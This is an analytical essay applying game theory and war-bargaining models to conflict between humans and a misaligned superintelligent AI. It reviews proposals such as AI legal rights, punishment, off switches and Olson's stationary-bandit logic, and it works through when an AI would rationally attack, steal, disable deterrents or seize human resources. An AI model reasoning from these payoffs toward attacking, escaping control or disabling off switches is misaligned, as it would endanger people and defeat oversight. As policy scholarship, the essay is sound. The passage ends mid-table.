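The law transfers a payoff of 1500 from humans to an AI that doesn't resist. An exploited AI now prefers obeying (1500) to attacking (1000), and humans prefer exploiting an obedient AI (3500) to leaving it alone (3000), so the only equilibrium is for humans to exploit the AI and for the AI to obey. But if humans left the AI to its own goals, it could get 5000 by attacking them.

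The peace also depends on the exact payoffs. The transfer must exceed 1000, or the AI will fight, and must leave humans with more than 3000, or they will have no reason to exploit the AI. When the payoff for an unopposed attack is 5000, any transfer between 1000 and 2000 works. Salib and Goldstein then reduce that payoff to 3999. The original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but even a transfer of 1000 would leave humans with only 2999, so no version of the right can work.

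This objection is weaker if the AI gains more from the right than humans lose by granting it, because the calculation assumes that the two amounts are equal. Keeping an unwanted AI in storage might cost its owner very little and be worth a great deal to the AI. If a right were worth 1100 to the AI and reduced humans' payoff by 100, humans would be left with 3899 and the arrangement would work even in the second case.

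Their other objection is that the law lacks credibility, because humans could repeal it once they felt strong enough to attack. The more generous the right, the more they would gain by repealing it. An AI that expects this is back in the original game, where its best choice is to attack now. Expecting the AI to grow stronger makes the problem worse by giving humans a reason to strike early, a difficulty studied in bargaining theory.

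### Trade under contract and property rights

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Their argument begins with an ordinary sale. A buyer and a seller each get 1 if they don't trade and 3 if they trade honestly. If one takes the other's goods or money and gives nothing back, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. Without courts, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and no sale takes place. If a court makes the cheat pay compensation and costs, so that each side ends up with 2 after a breach, honesty becomes the dominant strategy. By being honest, each side then gets 3 rather than 2 if the other is honest, and 2 rather than 1 if the other cheats.

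A contract between humans and an AI not to attack each other would achieve nothing, because no court could hold the winner of a war to it. But courts would survive the breach of a small contract, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time, so they could still enforce it. The AI also needs property rights to keep what it earns, and the right to sue so that people can't damage it until it accepts their terms.

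A single trade yields little compared with a war, but trade can continue indefinitely unless a war ends it. At 3 per round, each side gains more than 5000 from trade after 1667 rounds. Salib and Goldstein argue that from then on, trade yields more than even an unopposed attack, so both sides can trust each other to continue.

Two details make this result look stronger than it is. In their model, an attacker ends up with a total of 5000, however much it has already earned from trade. A real attacker would presumably keep its past earnings, so at each point it would compare the 5000 with the trade still to come. They also leave out discounting, which they say would only mean that more rounds were needed. But an endless stream of 3 per round has a present value of 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5000 only if the discount factor δ is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of rounds is enough. How much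 impatience this threshold allows depends on the length of a round. With one trade a day, an AI could discount the future by about 20% a year and still prefer to trade. With one trade a year, almost any impatience would lead it to attack. Larger gains from each trade would lower the discount factor required.

Mutual attack remains an equilibrium even with trade. If humans attack, the AI gets 0 by trading and 1000 by attacking. Salib and Goldstein concede that the rights they propose turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but in their appendix they call the peaceful equilibrium the only risk-dominant one. In a game like this, that means peace is the better choice for a player who thinks its opponent is equally likely to attack or trade. With the appendix's smaller payoffs, each side gets 12 from peace and 2 from mutual attack, while a lone attacker gets 10 and its victim gets 0. Attacking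 and trading are then each worth 6 at even odds, so the two equilibria tie.

More valuable trade would break the tie. The table uses the original payoffs again, on the assumption that humans will either attack at once or never attack.

| Total value of trade to the AI | Highest chance of human attack at which it still trades |
|---|---|
| 5001 | 0.1% |
| 6000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |

Trade that is only slightly better than conquest gives almost no protection against fear. It has to be much better.

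Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak. Humans would be giving up work they could have taken for nothing, and this sacrifice would be a convincing sign that they meant to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein answer the worry that early rights would be hard to withdraw by arguing that humans would unite to override them after an AI did something terrible. This is probably true, but it makes the sign less convincing, because an AI would know that it might lose its rights over a crime committed by a different AI.

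The proposal's evidence that trade promotes peace comes from research on human societies. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for centuries have less religious violence today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The people in these studies all had something to sell, and none could have managed permanently without the other side. The whole proposal depends on whether humans would still have anything to sell to a superintelligence, which these studies don't address.

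### When a threat of punishment works

Humans can also try to make an attack less worthwhile by threatening to punish it. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026) considers a misaligned AI that wants zinc, which humans own. The AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, humans can either do nothing or take the zinc back and impose a penalty, such as a fine, a cut in electricity or computing power, or the loss of internet access. The game's payoffs are illustrative and follow from the paper's assumptions.

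| | AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| AI buys the zinc | 5 | 5 |
| AI steals, humans do nothing | 8 | −6 |
| AI steals, humans punish it | −4 | −3 |

Backward induction solves a game like this by starting from the last move. After a theft, humans lose 6 if they do nothing and 3 if they punish the AI, so they punish it. The AI foresees that it would get −4 from stealing and 5 from buying, so it buys. The threat of punishment deters the theft, and humans never have to carry it out.

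A threat is credible only if whoever made it would find it worth carrying out when the time came. Now suppose that humans would lose 9 by punishing the AI, perhaps because hospitals and power grids depend on it. After a theft they would lose less by doing nothing, so the AI steals and gets 8. It would still steal if humans threatened it with a loss of 400 instead of 4, because it knows they wouldn't go through with it.

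Thompson concludes that humans might rationally tolerate some harm from AIs, as societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. An AI could exploit this by stealing in small amounts. If humans lose 2 from each theft and 3 from each punishment, they leave every theft unpunished, and after ten thefts they have lost 20. Humans would do better to punish the first theft if that prevented the other nine, but this reasoning applies only to a repeated game, and Thompson's sanctions game is played once.

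Punishment may also be uncertain. If the AI expects humans to catch and punish it with probability s, stealing is worth 8 − 12s, and buying is better only if s is above 25%.

This threshold rises steeply if the AI expects to be shut down even when it obeys. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal penalties add no deterrence under present law, because a misaligned AI already expects its owner to shut it down and humans can't threaten it with anything worse. They compare this to capital punishment, since no heavier sentence is possible. Suppose shutdown and the penalty for theft are equally bad for the AI, at −4 each, and an AI that gets away with stealing also escapes shutdown. The table shows how likely punishment must be to deter theft.

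| Chance that humans shut down an honest AI anyway | Value of honesty to the AI | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 63% |
| 90% | −3.1 | 93% |
| 100% | −4 | 100% |

Their argument is strictly true only in the last row, where even certain punishment leaves the AI indifferent. The other rows show that penalties can still deter an AI with some prospect of survival, but humans would have to be much better at catching it. Rights to own property and make contracts would give an AI more to lose, so they could make punishment effective as well as make peace more valuable. Salib and Goldstein would base penalties on how much an offence helped the AI escape human control. Many such offences would do no immediate harm, so ordinary damages would be zero.

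One proposed deterrent to a full-scale attack is an off switch that works only some of the time, which could be enough to keep an attack risky for the AI. Another is an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if humans lost. Losing the chips might harm an AI far more than it harmed people. The Soviet Union built an automatic system, known as Dead Hand, to launch nuclear weapons if its leaders were killed. Such a system makes the threat credible because nobody has to decide to carry it out after a defeat. But it could also go off by accident, and an AI might disable it before attacking.

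### When humans can no longer punish

An AI that humans cannot hurt has nothing to fear from them, but whether this makes people safer depends on why it would have attacked. In Salib and Goldstein's first payoff matrix, an AI that human attacks cannot affect gets 5000 by attacking and 3000 by ignoring humans, whatever humans do. Attacking is still dominant, but the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because the AI does better from war than from peace and so has no reason to look for a way out. Giving the AI a right to stay running also fails to keep the peace, since the AI obeyed only because resisting exploitation would have brought it 1000.

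If an unopposed attack is worth 2500 to the AI, the same loss of human power makes peace its dominant strategy, because it gets 3000 by leaving humans alone and no longer has to worry that they will strike first. An AI that would attack only out of fear therefore becomes less dangerous once humans can't hurt it. But this depends on why the attack was worth only 2500. If attacking would deprive the AI of something humans provide, the value stays low. If the value was low because humans could do damage while resisting, it rises as they weaken, and the AI attacks once it passes 3000.

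Contracts no longer restrain the AI once courts cannot make it pay. It can then take the goods and keep its money, for a payoff of 5. Humans could still refuse to deal with it again. If the AI expected 3 from every honest trade and 1 per round after a boycott, it would stay honest as long as its discount factor per round was at least 0.5. This is far below the 0.9994 needed to deter conquest, because cheating on one sale gains the AI much less. But a boycott works only if the AI cannot seize what people refuse to sell. A very powerful AI could, and Salib and Goldstein do not claim that the rights they propose would restrain an AI that needed nothing from humans.

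In Thompson's game, an AI that is immune to sanctions gets a payoff of 8 from stealing even if humans try to punish it, and trying only adds to their losses. Humans therefore stop trying, and in a single encounter the AI always steals. Because of this, Thompson looks for restraints that don't depend on punishment, such as an AI's interest in what people would keep producing if it left them enough to live on.

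## Bargaining to avoid a conflict, and why it can fail

An AI and humans that could badly hurt each other would both gain from a deal that avoided the damage. Fearon's question about why states go to war instead of making such a deal therefore applies to them too. Fearon argues that it isn't enough to say a country fights because it expects to gain more than it loses. That may explain why the country prefers war to its present position, but not why it would prefer war to every settlement its opponent might offer.

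### The bargaining range

Suppose an AI and humans are contesting resources, such as land, energy and computers, with a total value of 1. If they fight, the AI wins with probability p, the war destroys a share d of the resources, and the winner takes the rest. The expected value of war is then p(1 − d) for the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) for humans.

Humans prefer any settlement that gives them more than (1 − p)(1 − d). The AI won't accept less than p(1 − d), so the most it will leave to humans is 1 − p(1 − d). Both sides prefer peace if the human share falls between these limits:

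(1 − p)(1 − d) < human share < 1 − p(1 − d)

This is the bargaining range. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, war is worth 0.4 to each side and the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Its width always equals d, because the sides are bargaining over what the war would destroy. (Goldstein gives the limits as p(1 − d) and (1 − p)(1 − d), but those are the values of war to the two sides. Here both are 0.4, which would leave no range at all.)

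The range depends on each side's chance of winning a war, not on how the resources are divided today. Suppose humans own 95% of them and the AI has a 30% chance of winning, with d still at 0.2. War is worth 0.24 to the AI, much more than the 0.05 it has, so it would fight for a larger share. Humans can prevent this by raising its share to 24%. They would keep 0.76, while a war would be worth only 0.56 to them. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) points out that a satisfied party in this model always does better to appease a dissatisfied one, however large the concession, because it keeps everything the fighting would have destroyed.

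Fearon's result assumes that the sides recognise there is one true probability of victory, that they don't enjoy gambling, and that they can divide the stakes in any proportion. A dislike of gambling widens the range of settlements both sides prefer to war, because a settlement avoids the uncertainty of fighting. The third assumption could fail if, for example, the dispute were over a single computer that the AI needed whole. Powell replies that the sides could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the damage. But whoever lost the draw might refuse to hand over the computer, so the real obstacle is a lack of trust rather than the inability to divide it.

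### Disagreement about who would win

Optimism on both sides can eliminate the range. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 70% and humans put it at 40%, again with d at 0.2. The AI demands at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and humans demand at least 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The two demands add up to 1.04, more than there is to divide. No deal is possible whenever the AI's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the humans' estimate of it by more than d / (1 − d), which is 25 percentage points here.

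Goldstein expects AIs and humans to disagree unusually widely about who would win a conflict. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's benchmark scores into a chance of victory. The two sides might fight over information or control of the internet, for which there is little precedent, and biological weapons might have no effect on an AI. Developers have little insight into how their systems reach decisions, and the systems can behave in surprising ways outside their training conditions and may act within nanoseconds. Human rivals can often learn from their previous wars, but humans and AIs have never fought one.

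All this makes the odds hard to estimate, but Goldstein recognises that two sides can be equally unsure and still agree. He therefore adds that AIs may analyse evidence differently from people, that people who expect AIs to remain docile may take victory for granted, and that both sides may bluff. Only bluffing fits Fearon's idea of a rational explanation, because Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that rational agents with the same information reach the same estimate. Any disagreement between them must come from something only one side knows. Human overconfidence seems quite likely, but it doesn't support Goldstein's claim that war could break out even if both sides played their best strategies.

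Secret strength causes a war only if the side that has it can't safely reveal it. Fearon recounts that in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply announced its strength, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it. An AI that had found a flaw in the systems meant to contain it would have the same problem. It could prove its strength by revealing the flaw, but humans would then fix it.

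Baliga and Sjöström prove that if each side has private information about its own strength, and war would do little enough damage relative to that uncertainty, every negotiating procedure carries some risk of war. Suppose that each side's hidden strength could raise its chance of winning by anything up to 40 percentage points, with every value equally likely, and that war does each side damage worth a tenth of the stakes. War then breaks out at least 25% of the time, even if the sides can sign a binding treaty. A strong AI won't settle for a weak AI's share, but a weak AI would also claim to be strong if doing so carried no risk of war. Hidden information about how much each side would suffer from a war is less of an obstacle, because as long as both know the odds of victory, a mediator can propose dividing the stakes in proportion to those odds, and both will accept.

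Better information can also make war more likely. Powell notes that the British government became more willing to fight in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. Uncertainty can't explain a war like that.

### Shifts in power

Humans might agree with an AI about its present strength and still attack it because it is about to become much stronger. Suppose the contested resources yield benefits worth 1 in every period. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the whole stream is worth 10. Humans have a 60% chance of winning a war now, but only a 5% chance from the next period on. A war destroys a fifth of the benefits, so war now is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8 to humans.

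If humans keep the peace, they can get at most all of this period's benefits, worth 1. From the next period on, a war would be worth only 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 per period to them, and an AI that made all the later offers would give them no more than that. A stream of 0.04 per period is worth 0.4 when it begins and 0.36 today, so peace is worth at most 1.36 to humans, which is less than they can expect from attacking now.

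A permanent even split would be worth 5 to each side, while war is worth 4.8 to humans and 3.2 to the AI. But once the AI could get more by threatening war, it would have no reason to keep to the split. It can't compensate humans in advance, because they would need more than four periods' worth of benefits at once and only one period's worth exists. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them can't be trusted to keep it later.

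A preventive war is one that a side starts because it expects to grow weaker. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for this reason. On Fearon's analysis, the declining side may attack even if it does not expect to be attacked later, because it prefers war now to the peace it would have to accept once it was weaker. This can happen even when both sides judge each other's strength and motives correctly. More accurate measurements of AI would only confirm that the shift in power was coming. Goldstein adds that an AI that foresaw a preventive attack might also strike first.

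### How fast is too fast

In the example, war doesn't depend on letting the AI make all the later offers. Powell derives a condition under which no procedure can prevent it. Let B be the value of all present and future benefits, H the value to humans of fighting now, M the value to the AI of fighting now, and M′ the value to the AI of fighting next period. The sides will fight if

δM′ − M > B − (M + H)

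The left side measures how much the AI gains from the shift in power, and the right side measures what humans and the AI would together save by not fighting now. In the example, M is 3.2 and M′ is 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.6, so the left side is 0.9 × 7.6 − 3.2 = 3.64. The right side is 10 − 8 = 2, so humans attack. Even if humans could make all the later offers, they would have to leave the AI 0.76 per period to stop it from attacking, and peace would be worth at most 3.16 to them.

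For very patient players, the condition holds when the AI's chance of winning rises in one period by more than d / (1 − d). This threshold is 25 percentage points, the same as the gap that eliminated the range in the case of disagreement. Powell shows that it also applies to first strikes. If a side's chance of winning is more than 25 points higher when it attacks first than when its opponent does, no division of the stakes is safe from a surprise attack.

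A deal is possible if power shifts more slowly. Suppose the human chance of winning falls from 60% to 5% in eleven steps of 5 points each. An AI that made every offer could keep the peace by giving humans 84% of the benefits in the first period, 4 points less in each later period until their share reached 44%, and then 4% permanently. This works because each drop in power is small enough for the current period's benefits to compensate humans for it.

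This deal is worth 4.8 to humans, the same as an immediate war, so a slightly better offer would make them prefer it. But they still end up with 4% per period, just as they would after a sudden shift. Most of the deal's value to humans comes early, and people who live after the decline get very little. Slowing the growth of AI could therefore prevent a war without preventing the loss of power that humans would have fought to avoid.

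Goldstein expects the shift to be large and possibly sudden. More data and computing power have made AI systems more capable fairly predictably, but some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew. AIs that improve other AIs could speed up progress further. A sudden shift would also leave the weakening side less time to find allies or build up its strength. A preventive attack might even target another country. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states and finds a significant risk of war before one of them builds a superintelligence.

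### Deals that change the balance of power

Sometimes the deal itself would shift power. In Goldstein's two examples, an AI that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and humans who allowed AIs to improve themselves would face a stronger opponent. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because allowing a little of it would still shift power a little.

The sides can bargain over small shifts, however. Powell describes a model that Fearon published in 1996, in which every piece of territory a side gains also makes it more likely to win a war. If small concessions change its chance of winning only slightly, the sides never fight, because one side takes a little more each time and the other never finds it worth going to war to stop it. If war destroys a fixed share d of the benefits, only a jump of at least d / (1 − d) in the chance of winning is sure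 to cause one. Goldstein's pessimism is therefore more convincing for an off switch, which either works or doesn't, than for self-improvement in steps that humans can measure and stop.

Limited concessions do little good if neither side can commit to peace even for a short time. In an example from Baliga and Sjöström, an attacker's chance of winning is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its share of resources, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Suppose an AI with 10% of the resources threatens humans. To avoid war, humans would let its share rise to as much as 64%. But with 64%, the AI would have about a 76% chance of winning, so attacking would be worth about 66% of the resources to it, more than it would get from peace. It would need two-thirds of the resources before it preferred peace, and humans would rather fight than give up that much. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after an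 English king who paid Danish invaders to leave and found that they came back for more.

Peace can also fail because maintaining it takes too many resources. The basic model assumes that deterrence takes none. Suppose humans have a 90% chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of all resources, so their expected share from war is 72% of the original total. If they own 90% of the resources in peacetime but must spend 20% of the total on watching the AI forever, peace leaves them with only 70%. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower feared that the permanent cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

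### Limits on a war that has begun

Even if war breaks out, both sides might prefer to keep it limited. The Korean War, for example, did not spread to the territory of China or the United States. Goldstein models the choice between total and limited war as a stag hunt, with payoffs expressed as shares of the stakes.

| | Humans wage total war | Humans wage limited war |
|---|---|---|
| AI wages total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
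| AI wages limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Each side does best to match the other, and with these numbers it should limit its attacks only if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to wage total war. Schelling argued that enemies often use focal points, options that stand out to both sides, to settle on limits without discussing them. For example, people who must all name the same positive number without talking to each other tend to choose 1. In war, a shoreline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons can be a focal point.

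Many focal points depend on a symmetry between the two sides, which Goldstein thinks humans and an AI would lack. An army that spares enemy civilians can hope that the enemy will spare its own, but an AI may have no civilians or cities. If its data centres were in human cities, humans might be unable to attack it without killing their own people. Rules against biological weapons would protect only humans. Even tit for tat, the strategy of treating others as they have treated you, requires a way to tell which of one side's actions correspond to which of the other's.

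Fearon doubts that games of this kind cause much trouble, because a few parties who want the same outcome can simply talk. An AI and humans could write down limits in advance, however strange. But talk alone may not be enough, because a side that plans total war would also promise restraint, since it gets 0.3 if the other side holds back and 0.1 if it doesn't. The sides would need some way to check compliance, which is harder when they have no shared idea of what counts as a violation.

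Without focal points to limit it, a war would be much worse, but the prospect of such a war should also make it easier to agree on a deal beforehand, a benefit Goldstein doesn't mention. In his payoffs, mutual limited war leaves 0.8 of the stakes and mutual total war leaves 0.2. If both sides expect a limited war, d is 0.2 and the bargaining range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If they expect a total war, d is 0.8 and the range runs from 0.1 to 0.9. Even if each side were certain of winning a total war, it would demand only 0.2.

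### Goldstein's remedies and some objections

Goldstein proposes reducing disagreement about who would win through better tests of the capabilities that matter in war, research on how AIs reach decisions, war games, and AIs that analyse evidence as humans do. He would limit power shifts by capping the growth of AI capabilities and stopping AIs from improving other AIs. The cap addresses the more serious problem, since accurate tests can't make a rising AI's promises believable. But the cap depends on the tests, because nobody can enforce it without measuring the capabilities it limits.

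To create focal points, he suggests separating civilian from military AIs, giving AIs bodies, or giving them a territory such as Antarctica. He also draws on the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea that rivals could publish price lists for attacks. Humans might announce which computing cluster they would destroy for each city an AI destroyed. The threat would deter only an AI that couldn't move its work elsewhere. A territory could also become a source of power, and handing it over might lead humans into Ethelred's trap.

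Some of Goldstein's proposals conflict. He wants AIs to think like humans, which would make it easier for the two sides to agree on their odds of winning, but he also wants AIs to differ widely from each other so that they can't easily unite. He recommends trade and property rights, which might help if peace became valuable enough. He also recommends democratic institutions that include AIs, because democracies almost never fight each other. But the evidence for that comes from human states, and it is unclear whether voting would restrain an AI that could ignore the result.

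His analysis mostly treats humanity as one actor, but he also warns that leaders might start a war to make AIs a scapegoat for lost jobs. Powell's model of rival factions shows how this could prevent a settlement. Suppose a government gets 90% of what its country holds if it stays in power and 10% if it doesn't. It has a 30% chance of staying in power under peace and a 90% chance after a victory. If the country has an even chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of the stakes, the government will fight unless a settlement gives the country over 96% of the stakes, but the AI would concede at most 60%.

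*War Is in the Error Term* objects to Fearon's theory as a whole, arguing that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. This seems right for wars that result from private information, where the theory often gives only a probability. The objection applies less well to Powell's large and sudden shifts, which make war certain in his model. Any forecast about AI would still be uncertain, since nobody knows the values of p, d and δ.

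### Ants and the limit of the model

One reader objected to Goldstein that an AI catastrophe might resemble a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. Goldstein's argument excludes this case because it covers only AIs that anticipate human decisions and plan around them. But an AI could do this and still be so strong that it didn't need to bargain. Goldstein thinks strategic models don't apply to this situation, which is his ant-hill case.

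The formula still gives a bargaining range as p approaches 1. The least that humans will accept, (1 − p)(1 − d), approaches zero, and the most that the AI will leave them, 1 − p(1 − d), approaches d.

| AI's chance of winning (p) | Share destroyed (d) | Least humans accept | Most the AI concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.208 |
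| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As long as war would destroy something, some deal leaves both sides better off than fighting. Against an AI that is certain to win, humans can keep at most as much as they could destroy while losing. If the stakes were all the land on Earth and a war would ruin 1% of it, the AI would give up at most an area slightly smaller than Mongolia to avoid fighting. The less a war would destroy, the less the AI would give up, until it would concede almost nothing. Risk aversion in the AI doesn't help humans here, because an AI that is certain to win isn't taking a risk by fighting.

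Humans might get far less than d. If they expect nothing from a war, they are better off accepting almost any offer, so an AI that made the offers could give them close to zero. To get more, they would have to convince it that they would fight a hopeless war over the difference, perhaps with an automatic retaliation system like Dead Hand. Small mistakes about the odds of winning also become more dangerous. With d at 0.01, an AI that puts its chance of winning at 99.9% will concede at most about 1.1% of the stakes, while humans who put its chance at 95% will demand almost 5%.

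In this model, humans may not survive even if both sides avoid war. Suppose humans need 2% of the resources to stay alive. If a war would destroy 5%, the AI prefers leaving them 2% to fighting. If a war would destroy only 1%, the AI prefers fighting to leaving them 2%, even though both sides would in theory still prefer some smaller share to war. Any concession also lasts only as long as conquest remains destructive. Even an AI that is already certain to win can find ways to win with less damage, which would give it a reason to take back what it had conceded.

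The ant-hill case therefore follows from the model, and Goldstein is wrong to place it outside the model's reach. He is right that little remains to bargain over. Once d is zero, nothing humans do in a war affects the AI's best choice, and the game has become a decision problem. But the result depends on the assumption that the AI wants everything humans have and loses only what the fighting destroys. People could destroy most ant-hills with almost no effort, but they leave them alone because they would gain nothing. Fearon allows for this by measuring the costs of war relative to the possible gains, so even a trivial cost can outweigh a prize that the stronger side doesn't want.

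## When humans cannot resist but are still useful

Conquest can end the income that the losers would have kept producing, a loss that the bargaining model leaves out. Thompson bases most of his case for optimism on this loss. He argues that even if nobody could punish the misaligned AI in his zinc example, it would often hold back if it expected to deal with the same people again, and sometimes even if it didn't.

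### A ruler's stake in its subjects

The central idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China and taxed its people heavily. Olson asks why most people in the territory of one warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently preferred him to roving bandits such as White Wolf, whose army he defeated, even though both men were thieves. A bandit who moves on has no reason to leave anything behind, so his victims have little reason to produce more. A bandit who stays and keeps other thieves out collects more over time by taking only part of what people make, because they then keep working and investing. He also has a reason to stop anyone from killing or maiming them.

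Olson calls this stake in other people's output an encompassing interest. If a ruler collects a third of any increase in national income, he will spend on roads or policing until the last dollar spent raises that income by three dollars, one of which comes back to him. The same self-interest leads him to raise taxes until a further rise would shrink the economy so much that he collected less. Suppose output is 50 at a tax rate of 50% and 40 at a rate of 60%. The ruler collects 25 at the lower rate and 24 at the higher one, so he stops at 50%. McGuire and Olson (1996) formulated the argument mathematically in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*.

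Thompson puts a superintelligence in the ruler's place. Humans can't flee or fight, and the AI can either take everything at once or tax them every year. Let S be what it gains by seizing everything once, T the yearly tax, and s what it can still collect each year after a seizure has left people with little reason to produce. Taxing is worth T / (1 − δ) in total, while seizing is worth S now and s in every later year. The AI does at least as well by taxing if

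T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

With S at 100, T at 30 and s at 5, the threshold discount factor is 70 / 95, or about 0.74. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values taxing at 300 and seizing at 145, so it taxes. At 0.5, it values taxing at 60 and seizing at 105, so it seizes.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, since a digital mind with backups has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. But if an AI could increase its resources by 50% a year by reinvesting them, a unit received next year would be worth only two-thirds of a unit today, which is below the threshold. An AI that expected a newer model to replace it would also have reason to hurry. A ruler with no reason to care about future output has the same incentives as a roving bandit, and Olson notes that many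 monarchs with short horizons confiscated property, repudiated loans and debased their coins.

The size of the tax depends on whether people trust the ruler. Olson argues that an autocrat's promise never to confiscate wealth is never completely credible, because no judge can enforce it, so people invest less. If this reduced the yearly tax from 30 to 20, the threshold would rise to 0.84. Thompson suggests that an AI might commit to a fixed tax schedule or a hard cap on its share, as some rulers have done to encourage investment. He doesn't explain how anyone could enforce these limits.

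Some economists doubt the theory even for human rulers. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that much of Olson's argument treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. An AI that wanted only resources might fit the assumption better, but its subjects still might not live well. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning covers slavery, in which a patient owner would provide food, health care and education only as far as they increased what the owner could extract. Olson compares the ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf, but a rancher also slaughters cattle and keeps only as many as are profitable.

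### If the AI could use the resources itself

Thompson assumes that s is lower than T, because people who have lost everything produce little worth taking. This leaves out what the AI could make with their land, energy and materials if it used them itself. If that brought it 40 a year, with S at 100 and T at 30 as in the table, the threshold would be 70 / 60, or about 1.17. Since δ is always below 1, no amount of patience would protect humans.

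| Yearly yield after a seizure (s) | Lowest δ at which the AI taxes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 29 | 0.99 |
| 30 or more | never taxes |

Once s exceeds T, a more patient AI has more reason to seize. When s is 40, an AI with a δ of 0.9 gains 160 more by seizing than by taxing, and one with a δ of 0.99 gains 1060 more.

Thompson concludes that predation on an existential scale can happen only if enforcement, exit and patience all fail at once. That is true only if human output is worth more to the AI than whatever could replace it. He also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans, but he expects it to harm them only as a side effect, and suggests that they could pay it to stop. He describes this AI as indifferent to the resources humans hold, so it is hard to see what they would pay with. An AI could also want the land humans live on even if it had no use for their labour.

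The formula treats humanity as a single unit, but an AI might gain more by sparing only some people. Suppose the most productive tenth of people provide 25 of the 30 units of tax, and the AI could get 15 a year from the resources everyone else uses. It could then get 40 by taxing the productive tenth and seizing everyone else's resources, compared with 30 by taxing everyone. Olson observes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep captives, who couldn't produce enough above subsistence to justify guarding them. An AI's interest in human output would likewise protect only people who produced more for it than it could make from the resources they used.

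The balance between taxing and seizing would probably also shift over time. If better technology raised s from 5 to 40 over twenty years, a patient AI might tax people for years and then seize everything. People who saw this coming would invest less as the date approached, which would reduce the tax revenue and lead the AI to seize everything sooner.

### Leaving, or refusing to produce

Humans would have more leverage if they could move. In another of Thompson's models, several equally strong AIs each control a territory and can't raid the others. People stay if the local AI takes only a moderate share, but if it takes everything, they move part of their productive capacity to a rival that steals less. Thompson calls this a "market for theft", in which AIs compete for people by taking less from them.

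The condition for restraint is the same as for taxation, except that s is now what the AI can collect after people have left. The threshold is 0.74 if almost everyone can leave and s is 5, and 0.93 if many people can't leave and s is 25. Exit protects people only if the AI wants what they produce, because if it wants their land, they give it up without a fight by leaving. An AI that can take everything people own could presumably also stop them from leaving, as East Germany did with the Berlin Wall, but Thompson doesn't give it that option. He does recognise that the AIs might collude, which would trap people again.

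In his bleakest model, the AI has only one chance to take from humans, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims on the same people. With no future income to protect, it would seize any surplus it found. Humans can respond by producing only what they need to survive, so that an AI that wants more has to pay in advance. The idea comes from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), which studies producers and middlemen in late precolonial west central Africa. The middlemen were strong enough to plunder the producers, so the producers used credit to make trade more attractive than plunder and demanded tribute from travelling traders to compensate for the risk.

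In Thompson's version, the zinc is worth E to the AI when it arrives. Because the AI must pay first, the zinc's present value is βE, where β is the weight the AI gives to the later date. Ignoring humans and working on something else is worth I, so the AI pays if β is at least I / E. If E is 10 and I is 8, β must be at least 0.8. If the AI can get 11 elsewhere, it never pays. The AI can believe the humans' promise to deliver because it is strong enough to take what little they have if they don't.

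Under Thompson's payoffs, humans who are paid in advance get the full value of trade, while taxed humans get nothing in return for what they pay. He nevertheless describes human welfare as falling from each model to the next. The payoffs imply that people do better under an AI with no stake in their future than under one that lives off their work, which is an odd result. It arises because the model leaves out forced labour. A travelling trader can't make a village work for him all year, but a superintelligence with machines everywhere could punish anyone who stopped. The AI might also take back its payment when it collected the zinc, unless it had paid with something it couldn't recover, such as food that people had eaten or the formula for a vaccine.

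### What comparative advantage guarantees

All three models assume that humans make something the AI would rather get from them than produce itself. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, the theory David Ricardo developed to explain why countries trade. The theory implies that a superintelligence could gain from human work even if it were better than humans at every task.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, accepts the theory but denies that it would save humans. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) illustrates the theory with two imaginary countries.

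| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
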